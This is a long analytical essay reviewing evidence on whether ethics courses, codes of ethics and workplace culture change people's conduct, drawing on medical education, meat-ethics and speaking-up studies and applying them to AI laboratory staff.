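Ethics courses may change conduct only slightly, even if they improve moral judgment. Moral-judgment scores have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 with behavior. If better judgment fully explains that correlation, a course that raised judgment by 0.25 standard deviations would improve conduct by about 0.25 × 0.35, or 0.09 standard deviations, which is less than half of a conventionally small effect. The real figure could be higher if courses also work in other ways, for example by making people care more or by showing them that their colleagues care.

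Other fields have not settled whether ethics teaching changes conduct. Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, looked for studies of medical ethics teaching that had either a before-and-after measurement or an untaught comparison group. They found only 26, even with such lenient criteria. On research misconduct, *Reliability and validation of an attitude scale regarding responsible conduct in research* describes the evidence for ethics education as mixed.

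Some researchers record what trainees do rather than their test answers. *Effects of counseling professional ethics principles on midwifery professional codes of ethics* describes a program in which students attended a 12-hour workshop and ethics professors then contributed to their morning case reports for three months. Afterwards, the students respected patients' privacy, and met several other standards, in more than 75 percent of cases. But students present morning reports to an audience, and they have an obvious reason to be careful in front of people who have just trained them.

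### Courses that made people less likely to seek help

Many published evaluations cover courses whose designers wanted to show that the courses worked. In *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research has*, Antes, Wang and colleagues (2010) examined courses that universities were already running. Between 2005 and 2007 they contacted more than 200 instructors at 21 American research universities and medical schools. Forty instructors enrolled their courses, and 173 participants completed a test in which they read ethical problems and said what they would do.

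Participants' decisions did not become more ethical overall, and they became less ethical on business matters such as bidding for contracts. Participants improved at some parts of reasoning, including awareness of the situation and attention to their own motives. But they became less inclined to seek help or consider other people's perspectives, and more inclined to endorse deception, retaliation and avoiding personal responsibility.

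The decline in seeking help matters most for escalation. An engineer who finds a false police tip in a log has to involve someone else. A course could make the outcome worse if it left the engineer more alert to the problem but more determined to handle it alone, because the engineer might delete the tip from the queue, fix the instructions and tell no one.

Antes and colleagues suggest several reasons for the harm. Courses may overemphasize avoiding ethical problems, which could teach people to keep away from trouble instead of reporting it. They may also make students overconfident in handling such problems, or too sure that they are ethical people. Someone who has passed an ethics course and considers himself ethical may see less need for a second opinion.

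This study is weak evidence that ethics courses damage conduct. It averaged about four participants per course, and four out of five instructors did not take part. Those who volunteered their courses were probably more confident in them than most, which would make the poor results more worrying, but the few students who finished the test may not have been typical of their classes. The test also covered only imaginary problems, and a student who says they would not ask for help may still ask for it when facing a real one. Even so, the study is a strong reason to check for damage, particularly to help-seeking, before making a course compulsory.

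The style of teaching may matter a good deal. In the later meta-analysis of research-integrity courses, the most effective ones had learners work out how they personally would handle a problem, considering feelings and pressures as well as arguments. Courses built on intellectual discussion of cases did less well. This is encouraging for exercises like Prégent and Grinbaum's RoboCab taskforce, in which participants must choose and defend remedies. But the studies behind that finding counted planned behavior and confidence in one's own abilities as "behavior," so even their behavioral results may not measure what learners actually did.

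Applying ethical guidelines in class increased students' knowledge but did not clearly improve their judgment. Software engineering has a more direct test of the effects of a written code of ethics.

### A code of ethics and a remembered scandal

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) says its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested that claim on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, were told that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The rest were told that it was built on the ACM code, and they saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

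Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. The researchers had drawn most of the scenarios from questions that programmers had posted online, on topics such as collecting user data, being honest with customers and the responsibility to report problems. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any scenario, for students or professionals. The result was the same when they excluded students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page describing the company.

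The experiment randomly assigned who saw the code, but its results don't rule out a useful effect. On the reporting scenario, 71 percent of professionals who saw the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 59 percent of those who did not. With about 50 people in each group, the margin of error on that 12-point gap is about 18 points either way. The results table labels the answers only A and B, so the gap may not even favor reporting. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what the code adds to a general appeal, not whether such appeals work. McNamara and colleagues note that in other professions, several studies have found fewer unethical decisions when people have a code, while others have found no effect.

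One scenario asked whether the participant would write software to cheat a test, much as Volkswagen had done with its diesel cars. Afterwards, participants could say whether the scenarios reminded them of anything in the news. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case, and none of them would have written the software. The response counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students would have. Only one professional mentioned Volkswagen, and the same counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals would have written the software. The code seems not to have helped here, since 21 of the 49 professionals who saw it chose to cheat, as did 21 of the 56 who did not.

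McNamara and colleagues suggest showing developers how their decisions resemble notorious cases. Their results don't establish that companies should teach scandals instead of codes, because no one had assigned students to learn about Volkswagen. Students who follow news about corporate wrongdoing may care more about it to begin with, and they might have refused even if they had never heard of the case. Students who recognized the scenario also knew how the story ended, and so knew which answer would look foolish. Students who had already refused may also have been more likely to mention the scandal afterwards as a reason. An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching the case to a random half of a class and later presenting a different temptation.

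According to McNamara and colleagues, engineers in the real Volkswagen scandal raised objections with management but did not take their concerns to the authorities. If so, teaching them only to recognize cheating would have added nothing to what they already knew.

### Confidence is easier to raise than conduct

Neither of two recent studies of computing ethics shows that teaching changed what anyone did, though both report encouraging results. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed American computing students and professionals. Their questionnaire measures attitudes such as valuing ethics training, confidence in their ability to handle ethical issues, and belief that workplaces respond when employees raise concerns. About 62 percent of respondents to the second survey had completed a course in computing ethics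 or professionalism, and they scored higher on all three attitudes than those who had not. The differences were clearest for confidence and belief that workplaces respond.

The survey had a comparison group, the 38 percent who had not taken a course, but it was not a controlled experiment. People who chose an ethics course may already have been more confident about ethics. Some gains are also close to automatic, because the confidence scale includes the statement that the respondent is better informed about ethics than most other developers, and someone who has just taken an ethics course has good reason to agree.

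The survey also asked respondents who had met an ethical concern at work whether they had acted on it, such as by telling a manager or refusing to work on a project. Those who had acted scored somewhat higher on confidence and on belief that workplaces respond. These actions were self-reported, and the causation may be reversed, because people who objected and got results would naturally come to think that their employer listens. More importantly, Padiyath and colleagues compared action with attitudes and attitudes with courses, but never action with courses. Because both correlations were modest, course-takers could be more confident, and confident people more likely to act, without course-takers being more likely to act.

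Teachers should worry that people who had taken a course were also more inclined to believe that technology can solve any problem, or that a large enough dataset can overcome any bias. People who believed this also tended to believe that workplaces respond to ethical concerns. Padiyath and colleagues suggest that courses may present ethical problems as technical puzzles. An engineer who thinks that way might respond to the false police tip by writing a better filter for web forms, which would be useful but would leave the police unaware that the tip was false. As in the study of research courses by Antes and colleagues, teaching may have increased people's confidence without making them more likely to involve anyone else.

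Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics Training Agents*, tried a newer kind of teaching with 45 science and engineering undergraduates. Each group of three students worked with three AI participants and an AI moderator. The AI participants, which ran on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, played students with different ethical outlooks. One stressed care for people at the margins, another duties and worst cases, and the third practicality. For about an hour, each group imagined designing a contact lens with a built-in camera. They listed the people it might affect, wrote reviews from those people's points of view, identified problems and proposed solutions.

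Students rated their own ethical sensitivity before and after the discussion. Their ratings rose by *d* = 1.43 for awareness of ethical issues and by 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. These effects are nearly three times the average in the meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues, but they are based on self-ratings. One questionnaire item is about whether the student is aware that product design can unintentionally disadvantage certain groups. After an hour spent on that subject, almost anyone would agree more strongly. The study had no control group, such as students who had the same discussion without AI, and it did not measure conduct.

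The students' interviews are more informative than the scores. Some felt freer to disagree with an AI participant because they didn't think it could be hurt. But they also found that the AI participants tended to accept any proposal unless it was plainly wrong or dismissed ethics altogether, which made the debates shallower. This is a serious flaw in an exercise for speaking up, because a student who never meets resistance gets no practice at repeating an unwelcome point after someone has brushed it aside. Newer models could probably play a stubborn manager better, and the researchers could instruct them to. But a questionnaire can't show whether students would then be braver with a human manager.

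### What students bought for lunch

The best evidence that ethics teaching can change conduct concerns eating meat, a subject unrelated to research or computing. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer asked whether students who study the ethics of eating meat go on to buy less of it. Singer, a well-known advocate of vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected a substantial drop, while Schwitzgebel expected none, partly because his earlier research had found that ethics professors behave no better than other professors.

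In 2017 Schwitzgebel and colleagues divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals, discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant, and could also watch an 11-minute video that included footage of factory farms. The other group had a similar lesson on giving to charity. The researchers later obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students, from before and after the lesson. The students did not know that anyone would look at their purchases, so they had no reason to choose food to impress the researchers.

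Before the lesson, 52 percent of purchases of at least $4.99 (roughly the price of a meal) contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 percent among students whose lesson was about meat and stayed at 52 percent among those whose lesson was about charity. For the meat group, the odds ratio comparing purchases after the lesson with those before was 0.78. Most of the drop came from many students cutting down a little, and only one student in the records appeared to become a vegetarian.

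The study had weaknesses. In the spring term, the registration system sorted most students into groups more or less at random, but in the fall the sorting was less reliably random. All the teaching assistants who taught the meat lesson were vegetarians who had chosen the topic, so students may have responded to a likable example as much as to an argument. The researchers got the receipts unexpectedly, so they could not commit to an analysis in advance.

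The original plan was to give students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant and see what they ordered. The test showed no difference between the groups, with 10 percent of each choosing a meal without meat. That is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems, because only a third of the students used their vouchers and about 90 percent of meals at that restaurant contained meat. An odds ratio of 0.78 would have lowered that figure by only two or three percentage points, which would have been easy to miss with so few vouchers used.

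Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer dealt with some of these problems in a second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). In the fall of 2019, they gave the meat lesson to everyone in three classes and announced their main analyses beforehand. This time, most of the teaching assistants ate meat. Among the 113 students with receipts, meat fell from 51 to 42 percent of purchases of at least $4.99, while in a comparison group of 226 students not taking the classes, it went from 52 to 53 percent. The drop was about as large among students whose teaching assistants ate meat, so the first result probably did not depend on vegetarian teachers.

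The researchers in this study picked students with neighboring ID numbers as the comparison group instead of assigning students at random, and people who sign up for philosophy may be more open to changing their habits. The two groups bought meat at almost the same rate before the lesson, which helps, but it doesn't show that they would have responded to the lesson in the same way. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* describes the two studies as a randomized controlled trial and its direct replication, which overstates both. It also argues that similar teaching could probably strengthen open-mindedness and attachment to truth. That would help with candor, but whether an engineer reports an unwelcome result also depends on who will be unhappy to hear it.

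It is less clear which part of the lesson changed behavior. In the second study, half of the discussion groups watched the factory-farm video. It had no detectable effect on opinions, and slightly more than half of students agreed afterwards that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, whether or not they had seen it. But among students who saw the video, meat fell from 51 to 37 percent of the larger purchases. Among the others it fell only from 50 to 47 percent, which could easily be due to chance. When the researchers counted all purchases, including snacks, they did find a drop among students who had not seen the video, but it was barely statistically significant. So argument alone may have changed behavior a little, and vivid footage may have changed it more.

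Opinions were also a poor guide to behavior. In the first study, students' agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical correlated at only −0.13 with the share of their purchases that contained meat. Even a stated plan to avoid factory-farmed meat whenever there was an alternative correlated at only −0.22. A company that judged a safety course by asking staff what they now believed or planned to do could badly overestimate or underestimate the course's effect on their conduct.

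Teaching can also backfire. After the charity lesson, which criticized spending on luxuries, students were less willing to say they would avoid such spending than students who had studied the ethics of eating meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some may have resented the challenge, while others may have realized how much they would have to give up. Acting on safety training means risking promotions and friendships, so the training could provoke the same reaction.

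### From the cafeteria to the team meeting

Buying lunch, like acting safely at work, is a real choice that involves a small sacrifice, happens outside the classroom, and isn't graded. The meat studies are therefore evidence against the most pessimistic view, that ethics classes never change anything except what students write in exams.

Challenging an employer is much harder than eating less meat. A student who skips a burger needs no one's permission and risks no one's anger. She has already been taught what the problem is and what to do about it, so she has little to notice or work out for herself. She can try again every day, and even a half-hearted effort counts, because eating meat less often is an improvement on eating it as usual. An engineer has none of these advantages when something is wrong in a log. She has to notice the problem unprompted, she may be wrong about it, and she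 may have only one chance to act before the system launches. If she raises it only in a remark that the team lead can dismiss, she may achieve nothing.

The findings should apply best to routine precautions that an engineer can take alone, such as running an exercise on offline copies of webpages or checking where a form leads before submitting it. Candor is a harder case because, although a researcher can write up a failed experiment without anyone's permission, somebody will read the write-up and may not like it. Escalation is the hardest because it means opposing someone with power over one's career. Training in which people rehearse challenging a senior colleague addresses escalation more directly than any philosophy class.

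Even a small effect could be valuable if only one person needs to report a problem. If five engineers see the same alarming log and each independently has a 10 percent chance of escalating it, the chance that at least one will is about 41 percent. Raising each engineer's chance to 17 percent, an increase equal to the seven-point drop in the first meat study, would bring that to about 61 percent. But colleagues rarely act independently. Each may assume that someone else has already reported the problem, or take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, and then a small change in each person's willingness would help much less.

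The effects of teaching may also fade before students need what they learned. Schwitzgebel and colleagues found effects that lasted at least several weeks, but they also describe a longer experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante with 215 students at Occidental College. Some of the students' economics classes included a lesson of about 55 minutes on the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. The share of those students' meals that contained meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, then slowly returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. Those students could practice what they had learned at every meal, whereas an engineer may go years between taking a course and finding a problem that needs escalating.

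## Whether working life wears ideals down

A company may spend hours or weeks teaching new researchers about caution and candor, but they then spend years learning from what their colleagues and managers do. Since the early 1990s, medical researchers have studied the equivalent years in hospitals. Many medical students believe their principles weakened during that time. Repeated surveys of students give less consistent results, and most of them measure empathy rather than honesty or willingness to object.

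### How the hidden curriculum works

The education researcher Philip Jackson introduced the term "hidden curriculum" in 1968 for what children learn from the routines of school, such as waiting their turn, rather than from its lessons. Hafferty and Franks applied the idea to medicine in 1994. Hafferty later distinguished the hidden curriculum, which works through an organization's structure and culture, from an "informal curriculum" that works through interactions between people, such as a senior doctor's remark about a patient in the corridor. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, and trainees experience both at once.

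Suppose a medical student has been watching what earns praise on the ward. The senior doctor compliments whoever has the test results ready and says nothing to a classmate who spent 20 minutes with a confused patient. The student has also begun to copy the resident, who is good at the job and gets forms signed quickly. Then the student notices that a patient has signed a consent form without understanding it. When the student mentions this, the resident smiles and says that everyone worries about that at first. Nobody has said that consent is unimportant, but the student now knows that this concern marks a person as a beginner, and doesn't raise it the next time.

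Afterwards, the student may still believe that the patient deserved a better explanation but keep quiet, or may gradually stop noticing such patients. Only the second is ethical erosion, a weakening of the trainee's ideals or standards. The two look the same to an observer on the ward, but a student who is merely silent may speak up once a more receptive doctor takes over.

The same process can teach good habits. A student who sees a surgeon tell a family about her own mistake, and sees colleagues respect her for it, learns candor without a lecture. *Effects of the Hidden Curriculum in Medical Education* (Parra Larrotta, Hernández Rincón and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 papers and found that 27 described at least one benefit, most often the formation of a professional identity. Seventeen described some harm, such as reinforcing hierarchy. These counts don't show that the benefits outweigh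 the harms, because the review left out quantitative research, did not assess the quality of the papers, and counted a passing mention of a benefit the same as careful documentation of one.

### Four places to look in an AI laboratory

In 1998 Hafferty named four places where a medical school's hidden curriculum is easiest to see: its policies, evaluations, resource allocation and slang. The rest of this discussion applies his list to an imaginary AI laboratory to suggest where to look. It is not a finding about any company.

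A laboratory might require a safety review before any experiment that gives a model live internet access. A new researcher learns how seriously the laboratory takes this rule the first time it conflicts with a launch date. If a director grants an exception in an afternoon and records no reason, the researcher learns that the review can be skipped when people are in a hurry. An investigator could count the exceptions and note who asked for each one and how long the decision took. A high count wouldn't prove that the laboratory is careless, because a badly drafted rule also needs many exceptions.

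*Evaluation.* People pay attention to what their institution asks about. For *Missed opportunities in the way medical schools evaluate the ethical domain* (2019), dos Santos, Schoueri and colleagues asked 121 randomly chosen Brazilian medical schools for the forms students use to review their hospital rotations. Of the 49 schools that took part, 26 had such a form, and only 13 of those included any question about ethics. Two schools asked about bad ethical experiences, and one asked whether students had seen a patient mistreated. Of the 465 questions on the forms, 186 concerned organization, such as whether students received enough information on the first day, and 36 concerned ethics. Dos Santos and colleagues did not study what students learned from the forms, but a student could reasonably conclude that the school cared more about organization than about ethics.

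A laboratory's equivalent is the performance review. When an engineer delays a launch for a week to investigate a strange log entry, everyone can see the delay. If the investigation prevents an accident, the engineer has no visible result to put on the review form. Staff will notice whether anyone has ever been promoted after stopping a run, and whether the people who shipped a flawed system on time did better.

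*Resource allocation.* An AI laboratory has limited computing power, skilled staff and attention from senior people. It might reserve processors for safety tests, or run the tests overnight on whatever the product teams leave free. If it kept complete logs of its models' actions but gave nobody time to read them, new staff would learn that logs are for explaining incidents afterwards. Budgets are harder to fake than mission statements, but they can still be a misleading sign of a laboratory's priorities, since some safety work is cheap and a large budget can pay for work that never affects a launch.

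American hospital staff have long used the slang word "gomer," from "get out of my emergency room," for an elderly patient they would rather not treat. In AI, a "doomer" is someone who expects the technology to end in disaster, and a "decel" is someone who wants to slow it down. The "alignment tax" is the performance or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. It is a useful technical term, but a tax is also something people try to minimize. A newcomer who hears the team laugh at a colleague as a doomer learns that raising a similar worry may get them laughed at too. But people also joke about things they take seriously, so an investigator would have to find out whether the team later looked into the colleague's worry.

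### Students who thought their principles had eroded

The phrase "ethical erosion" comes from Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis (1994), in *Do clinical clerks suffer ethical erosion?* In 1992 and 1993 they mailed an anonymous survey to 1,853 third- and fourth-year students at six Pennsylvania medical schools. Students at that stage work in hospitals as junior members of a medical team. Of the 665 who replied, 62 percent believed that at least some of their ethical principles had eroded or disappeared.

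Ninety-eight percent of the students had heard doctors refer to patients in derogatory terms. Sixty-one percent had seen what they considered unethical behavior by other members of their team, and about half of those students felt like accomplices. Fifty-eight percent said they had done something they believed was unethical, 52 percent said they had misled a patient, and 80 percent reported at least one of the two.

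If 80 percent reported at least one of the two and 58 percent reported an unethical act, the other 22 percent had misled a patient but did not report doing anything they believed was unethical. The published summary does not point this out. Some may have had good reasons, such as leaving bad news for a senior doctor to deliver. Others may have come to see misleading a patient as an ordinary part of the job, as someone whose ideals had eroded would. Asking people only about their guilt will miss anyone whose standards have already changed.

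Sixty-seven percent of the students had felt bad or guilty about something they had done on the wards. People don't usually feel guilty for breaking a standard they have abandoned, so many of these students had probably kept their ideals but failed to live up to them.

Feudtner and colleagues also found that students who had witnessed unethical behavior were more likely to have acted improperly themselves, either to fit in with the team (odds ratio 1.45) or for fear of a poor evaluation (odds ratio 1.37). Those who had acted improperly for fear of a poor evaluation were more likely to report that their principles had eroded (odds ratio 2.25). The summary describes them as about twice as likely to report erosion, which overstates the difference because erosion was so common. If 55 percent of the other students reported erosion, an odds ratio of 2.25 would mean that about 73 percent of those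 who had acted improperly for this reason did.

This pattern fits the step-by-step account of the hidden curriculum, in which trainees watch, conform and then change their minds. It also fits other explanations, such as that students who were more alert to ethics may have noticed more bad behavior in others and in themselves, and then judged their own decline more harshly. All the answers came from one survey, so the order of events is known only from the students' memories.

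The larger problem is that 64 percent of the students did not reply. The share of all students who felt some erosion could be anywhere from 22 percent, if none of the nonrespondents did, to 86 percent, if all of them did. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, but troubled students had more reason to fill in the form, so the survey may overstate it. Even 22 percent would be more than 400 students at six schools, so the survey is good evidence that many students felt they were getting worse, but much weaker evidence of how many did.

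### Empathy in the third year

In *The devil is in the third year*, Hojat, Vergare and colleagues (2009) studied 456 students who entered Jefferson Medical College in Philadelphia in 2002 and 2004. The students completed an empathy questionnaire on the day they arrived and again at the end of each of their four years. Average empathy barely changed in the first two years, which students spend mostly in classrooms. It fell significantly in the third, when they start caring for patients, and did not recover before graduation. The pattern was similar for men and women and across medical specialties.

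The questionnaire was the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, which Hojat and other researchers at the college had developed. As Voultsos, Galanis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Greek Jefferson Scale of Empathy*, students rate their agreement with 20 statements from 1 to 7, so total scores run from 20 to 140. The scale focuses on understanding a patient's experience rather than sharing the patient's feelings. Some statements are about whether such understanding matters in treatment, so a student who comes to doubt its medical value can score lower while still treating patients as kindly as before.

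A much larger survey, described in Physician's Weekly, found a similar pattern. Hojat and colleagues surveyed 10,751 students at 41 American schools of osteopathic medicine, whose graduates practice as fully licensed physicians. Students in the two clinical years scored significantly lower than those in the two classroom years, but with so many respondents, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant.

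Medical students have offered reasons for the decline in empathy. Howick, Dudko and colleagues (2023), in *Why might medical student empathy change throughout medical school?*, combined 16 interview-based and similar studies covering 771 students. In 15 of the studies, students mentioned a stressful working culture, with long hours and strong competition. In 12 they discussed role models, some of them poor, and in ten they discussed the priority their schools gave to biomedical knowledge. They described adapting by becoming cynical, keeping patients at a distance or growing used to suffering. Students mostly thought formal teaching was helpful, but some complained that exams reduced empathy to a list of boxes to tick, so the teaching could also contribute to the decline.

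These accounts show how a hidden curriculum might change people, but they can't establish that it does. Howick and colleagues included only studies that set out to explain changes in empathy, so most of the students were explaining a decline that the interviewers had already suggested. The reviewers also had concerns about possible bias in all but one of the studies. Some students reported the opposite, saying that meeting patients with very different lives had made them better at seeing another person's point of view.

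Growing used to suffering may be the adaptation most relevant to AI. A researcher who reviews model logs might read thousands of harmless entries for every dangerous one and stop reacting to odd behavior, much as nurses stop responding to alarms that are usually false. This would weaken the researcher's moral sensitivity, the first of Rest's four components, even if their intentions stayed good.

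### How large is the decline?

The best-known challenge to this research is *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2010), by Colliver, Conlee and colleagues. They reexamined 11 studies of medical students and residents published between 2000 and 2008. On rating scales with five, seven or nine points, the changes in average empathy ranged from a rise of 0.1 points to a fall of 0.5, with an average fall of about 0.2.

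Researchers usually report the sum of a student's ratings, which makes changes look bigger. A fall of 0.2 points on each of the Jefferson scale's 20 statements becomes a fall of 4 points in the total. Colliver and colleagues considered a change of 0.2 too small to predict worse care. But the importance of a change depends on how much students differ from one another, not on whether their ratings are added or averaged. In *Longitudinal trajectories of empathy among chinese medical students* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 12 points on the total, so a 4-point fall is an effect size of about 0.34, between small and medium.

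The reviewers' objection to self-report is stronger. Students rated their own empathy, and as far as the reviewers knew, nobody had checked any of the three questionnaires against patients' opinions. A student might also mistake feeling unprepared or short of time for a loss of empathy.

Later studies disagree. Andersen, Johansen and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the trajectory of medical students' empathy*, reviewed 30 studies published between 2010 and 2019. Fourteen found lower empathy among students further along in their training. The other 16 found higher or unchanged empathy, or mixed results.

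### How a survey can create or hide a decline

Of those 30 studies, 24 were cross-sectional, meaning they compared students in different years at about the same time. A longitudinal study follows the same students as they advance. Cross-sectional studies are quicker, but they can make a difference between classes look like a change in people. If a school starts selecting applicants for empathy, its first-year students will outscore its final-year students even if nobody changes. *The integrated curriculum and student empathy* reports that average empathy scores in six successive classes at one American medical school, 493 students in all, already differed significantly when first measured.

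Longitudinal studies avoid that problem, but some participants drop out, which can shift the average score even if nobody's empathy changes. For example, if half of 100 students always score 120 on an empathy survey and the other half always score 100, the average is 110. If everyone answers the first survey but only half of the high scorers answer the last, the average falls to about 107. If half of the low scorers drop out instead, it rises to about 113.

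Dropout on this scale is normal. In the four studies for which Colliver and colleagues had response rates by year, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the first and last years of training. They noted that the missing students could be burned out, which would hide a decline in empathy, or highly empathic and tired of repeating themselves, which would exaggerate one. Uneven response rates also affect cross-sectional studies. *Does empathy decline in the clinical phase of medical education?*, a study at Leicester's medical school in England, found a drop in empathy of only 1.82 points, and first-year students had responded at a higher rate than the others.

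Hojat and colleagues partly answered this objection. They could match questionnaires from 121 students across all five surveys, and those students showed the same decline as the rest. Dropout therefore can't explain the decline in that group, but those students were only about a quarter of the sample and may not have been typical.

The choice of scale also matters. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, the other common questionnaire, measures empathy in everyday life rather than in medicine. One study that Colliver and colleagues cite found a correlation of only about 0.4 between the Jefferson scale and the part of the index that measures concern for others. University of Chicago's *Study challenges perception that empathy erodes during medical school* describes 2017 research that criticized earlier work for relying on a single self-report scale of one kind of empathy. Voultsos and colleagues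 also suggest that the Jefferson scale's popularity may partly explain the number of reported declines.

Li and colleagues used both questionnaires at Fudan University in Shanghai between 2019 and 2023. General empathy stayed stable, while scores on the Jefferson scale were 11.57 points lower in the fifth year than in the first. Training therefore seems to reduce empathy toward patients without changing the rest of a person's character.

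However, the 11.57-point figure compares students of the same age, and students get older as they study. In the same statistical model, compared with students aged 19 or younger, those aged 20 to 22 scored 5.65 points higher and those aged 23 to 25 scored 12.27 points higher. For a student who started at 19 or younger, the model implies a net fall of about 6 points by the fifth year if the student was then 22, and a rise of less than 1 point if 23. Age and year of study advance together, so the data provide little information for separating their effects. Only 104 of the 210 students answered more than once, which makes the separation even less reliable.

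Of the 13 longitudinal studies that Li and colleagues count in earlier reviews, ten found a decrease in empathy, two found no change and one found an increase. Several later studies did not find a decline. Ardenghi, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Does Medical Curriculum Impact on Empathy?*, followed 336 Italian students from their second year to their fifth and found that the average Jefferson score rose from 112.8 to 115.6. At the American school with six classes, where students met patients early and throughout the program, empathy at the end was either higher than at the start or no different.

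The largest rise was at the University of Navarra in Spain. Díez, Rodríguez-Díez and colleagues (2025), in *Increase in self-reported empathy during medical school training*, followed a class that attended six four-hour workshops on subjects such as compassion and integrity. After each workshop, students wrote about an experience on the wards and discussed it with a doctor. Their Jefferson scores rose by about 7 points over six years. But about 2 points of that rise came during the third year, before the workshops began, and the study had no comparison group. Of the 169 students who started, only 61 completed the Jefferson scale all four times.

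An earlier study by the same research group at Navarra is more revealing about measurement. It compared final-year students who had taken the program with the previous year's class, who had not. Actors trained to play patients rated the students who had taken the program as more empathic, but the two groups rated themselves about the same. Andersen and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in a 2010 American study, in which third-year students rated their own empathy lower than second-year students did but showed more of it in a practical exam. Experience may have made the third-year students more skilled and more aware of their failings.

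In the Pennsylvania survey, too, some students who reported ethical erosion may have been judging themselves by higher standards than they had when they arrived. The evidence supports a decline in self-rated empathy at some schools, particularly when students begin clinical work. It does not show that training generally wears people down, and it is weak evidence about candor or escalation, because a doctor can feel less for patients and still report every error.

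### Reforms aimed at individuals

Medical reformers have seldom proposed changing the structure of institutions, though that is the obvious remedy if institutions teach through their structure. *Humanism, the Hidden Curriculum, and Educational Reform* (2015) analyzed 200 texts and found that proposals mostly targeted students and teaching staff, with very little attention to organizations or the wider social and political conditions around them. The texts also focused heavily on the hidden curriculum's bad effects, especially the moral erosion of doctors.

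Workshops are easier to organize than a new promotion system, and a dean can usually require one without anyone else's agreement. But they don't examine whether the people in charge contribute to the problem. The Navarra program mainly takes this approach, although the school also encouraged supervising doctors to set a good example. The American school changed how training itself is organized by bringing students into contact with patients from the start. Neither study can show which approach works better, because neither compared its students with similar students trained differently.

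Measurement is part of the difficulty. Researchers can survey students in ten minutes, but they have few standard ways to measure a hidden curriculum, and the two questionnaires they use most cover only how patient-centered care is. A school that changes its promotion criteria may therefore have no accepted way to show that the change helped. An AI company would be similarly tempted to train its engineers and leave its launch schedule alone.

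### Erosion among AI researchers

No published study appears to have followed the same AI researchers over time to see whether they become less cautious, less candid or less willing to escalate concerns. The closest longitudinal evidence is Cech's finding that engineering students' concern for public welfare fell during college. The software engineers studied by Widder and his colleagues seemed frustrated but still concerned about ethics, though anyone who had stopped having ethical concerns was less likely to take part.

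A company could easily misread its own staff surveys, because employees leave. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers are very concerned about safety. Over two years, half of those 40 resign, along with six of the other 60, and the company replaces all 26 with new hires who have the original mix of views. The share who are very concerned would fall from 40 to about 30 percent even though nobody had changed their mind. Some AI company staff have resigned over safety, so this could happen. The company's culture would still have changed, and newcomers would have fewer cautious colleagues to copy.

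It is also hard to tell erosion from learning. A researcher who objected to a type of experiment and then watched 50 of them run harmlessly has some reason to worry less. But an uneventful record can also make people accept a danger that is still there. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance." It could happen while the engineers still cared about the astronauts, so a questionnaire about their values might not have revealed the problem.

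## Whether training to speak up survives hierarchy

Medical trainees who have kept their ideals may still say nothing when someone senior makes a mistake. Hospitals and airlines have tried to change this by teaching people what to say and having them rehearse it. Researchers can test this training more directly than a classroom ethics course, by having an actor make a dangerous mistake in a simulated emergency and watching who objects. Short workshops have not reliably made people more likely to object in these simulations. The most impressive results come from programs that also changed how teams work, so it is hard to tell whether anyone became more willing to challenge a superior.

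### An order over the telephone

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on hospital nurses who did not know they were taking part. A man telephoned each nurse on her ward, gave the name of a doctor she had never met, and asked her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He said he would sign for it later. The researchers had invented the drug and put a bottle of harmless pills in the medicine cabinet, labeled with a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Astroten was not on the hospital's approved list, and the rules did not allow nurses to take such orders by telephone. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses were on their way to give the overdose when an observer stopped them.

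Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students and asked what they would do. Thirty-one said they would refuse. Those answers would have been a poor predictor of behavior on the wards, where nearly all the nurses complied.

Eleven of the 21 nurses who went wrong said afterwards that they had noticed the dose was too high. The other ten had not noticed, which in Rest's terms is a failure of moral sensitivity. Teaching those ten how to challenge a doctor would not have helped them that evening.

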